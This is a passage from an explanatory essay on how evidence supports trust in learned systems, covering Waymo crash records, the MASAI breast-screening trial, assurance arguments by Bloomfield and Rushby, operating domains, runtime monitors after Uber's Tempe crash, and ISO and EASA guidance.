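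The figures also combine every software release, and a good record for one version doesn't guarantee a good record for the next, as with D'Amour and colleagues' retrained networks. An 82 per cent reduction still leaves about 180 injury crashes, which nobody could have identified in advance from the averages.

### A randomised trial of breast screening

The evidence for AI in breast screening includes a randomised trial, which is a stronger design. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of MASAI, a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

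Breast screening with AI found 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups, so false alarms were no more common with AI. In women with extremely dense breasts, where cancers are hard to see, screening found 71.1 per cent of cancers with AI and 60 per cent without it.

Researchers count a cancer as missed if it appears between one screening and the next. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 of these interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Together with the detection rates, these figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening,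 some of which might have grown too slowly to cause harm.

The women were assigned to groups at random, so the groups should have been alike even in ways nobody measured. Waymo's comparison has to adjust for differences between groups, and can adjust only for those it has data on. Even with randomisation, the result may not apply to other clinics, machines or versions of the software.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system did well on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. When researchers ran it live at 12 new sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the data had shifted enough that they had to reset its thresholds.

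*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 of the system, which was used in the MASAI trial, with version 2.1 on the same mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1 per cent. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share was about 45 per cent in both versions. More than half of the interval cancers therefore got a lower score, so a lower score does not rule out cancer.

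### Whether anyone needs to understand the mechanism

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that records like these can't support very high confidence on their own, and that for critical components engineers also need a thorough understanding of the design.

In their argument, understanding a system multiplies the value of testing it. A run of n hours without failure gives, by itself, only an even chance of another n hours without failure. If engineers have examined the system's design and are 95 per cent confident that it contains no faults, the same run supports a prediction of about 10n more failure-free hours. With that confidence, a new type of aircraft that will fly 100,000 hours in its first year can enter service after 10,000 hours of failure-free testing, and the first year's record then helps to justify the second year of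 service.

Bloomfield and Rushby think such an examination is infeasible for neural networks, because their internal workings come from training and nobody understands them in detail. They therefore want to trust learned components as little as possible and to guard them with simpler systems, some of which engineers can build and check in the ordinary way.

Bloomfield and Rushby call the contrary view the trustworthiness perspective. Its supporters trust the learned component itself if developers have trained, tuned, restricted and tested it carefully. Waymo's approach is partly similar. Before each release, the company sets out a structured argument, supported by validation tests, that the system is safe enough, and it later checks that argument against the crash record. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that both perspectives have merit and that many real systems will combine them.

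The disagreement matters more when failures must be very rare. Human drivers have about four injury crashes per million miles on Waymo's streets, and Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so evidence about injuries accumulates quickly. Fatal accidents are much rarer. Bloomfield and Rushby put the US rate at a little over ten per billion miles. At that rate, there would be about three in the distance Waymo has covered. Waymo says it has too few miles to compare deaths. For an aircraft system that must fail no more than once in a billion hours, no fleet could collect enough evidence in time. Bloomfield and Rushby allow testing and experience a larger role when the required failure rate is modest.

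In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that a lack of evidence linking a model to a phenomenon, rather than the model's opacity, limits how well we can understand the phenomenon through it. Doctors have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to skin cancer, so a network that classifies moles can add to their understanding even if nobody can follow its calculations. No such evidence supports a network said to infer people's sexual orientation from their faces.

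The sepsis model fits Sullivan's argument well, because its form was simple but the link between billing codes and the onset of sepsis was weak. The skin-cancer classifier is a harder case, since it relied on doctors' ink marks even though the link between moles and cancer was sound. Evidence for a link doesn't show that a particular model uses it, and looking inside the model is one way to find out. Sullivan's argument is also about understanding phenomena, whereas an engineer may only want to know when a prediction will be wrong.

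In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors should care more about whether a medical AI system has proved accurate than about whether anyone can explain it. London pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that the mechanism of lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, is still uncertain.

MASAI is close to a drug trial, and its result deserves similar weight. But lithium tablets made next year will contain the same substance as those tested in a trial, while a model's behaviour can change after a software update or when a new scanner changes its inputs. Drug trials also leave doctors uncertain about the next patient, which they manage with dose limits, lists of people who shouldn't take the drug, and blood tests during treatment. Engineers have similar precautions for learned systems.

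### Operating domains and monitors

The first precaution is to restrict the conditions in which the system operates. The set of conditions in which designers intend a system to work is called its operational design domain. Engineers who can't calculate the limits within which a system will perform acceptably can choose a smaller domain, test the system there and keep it from running outside it.

Uber's domain in Tempe consisted of mapped routes, speeds up to 45 miles per hour, and any weather except heavy rain and snow. The software could take control only on a mapped route, while the operator was responsible for judging the weather. The crash happened inside the domain, at night, which Uber allowed, on a dry, mapped road at a permitted speed. The listed conditions didn't include how people might cross the road.

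Restricting when a model is used can also exclude cases it is meant to detect. Epic's second model is unreliable during a patient's first hour in hospital if there is no blood count yet, so its developer advises against using those scores. Wong and colleagues had to leave out 30 per cent of the sepsis cases at Michigan because those patients had developed sepsis before the model could give a reliable score.

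The second precaution is a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the system while it operates and intervenes if something looks wrong. The check can be simple. A car travelling at 20 metres a second and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 7), or about 29 metres, to stop once the brakes are fully on. A monitor could apply the brakes whenever something solid in the lane is closer than that plus a margin, without having to classify the object as a bicycle or a pedestrian.

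A guard would still need to detect that an object is solid and in the way. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that guards for self-driving cars usually depend on machine learning to perceive their surroundings. They suggest using several different kinds of guard, with simpler ones checking the more complicated ones. But a guard that brakes too readily is also dangerous, which is why Uber had added its one-second delay.

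The car in Tempe came with Volvo's emergency braking system. Uber had turned it off during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so the true benefit may have been smaller. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's system available during automated driving.

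Uber had relied on a human operator as the main safeguard, but the operator was looking down towards the phone for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. People find it hard to keep watching a system that rarely fails. The radiologists in MASAI had a more active job, since at least one of them read every mammogram.

Monitors also work best where there is a safe way to stop. A car can usually brake, and a doctor can order another scan. But if a sepsis model withholds an alert because its uncertainty is high, a patient with sepsis goes untreated unless someone else notices the condition.

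### What the standards ask for

Standards bodies have started to include these precautions in their guidance. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI in safety-related equipment, gives guidance but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check the first class under existing safety standards. Those standards aren't enough for the second, but engineers can identify the properties the system needs and methods of achieving them. They can't yet do this for the third. The report also describes using a second component to supervise an AI component and keep its behaviour within safe limits.

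The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. In November 2025 it proposed its first detailed rules on trustworthy AI and opened them for consultation. Under the 2024 guidance, a manufacturer has to define the operating domain, show that the training and test data cover it, and monitor during flight whether inputs stay inside it. Inspectors can examine this evidence in place of readable code, but the manufacturer must still show that the domain's definition includes every condition that matters.

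Under the guidance, manufacturers should also quantify how well the model generalises. Both a theorem and a held-out test give an average over the operating domain, so a pilot still has to decide whether to rely on the model's output for the current landing approach.
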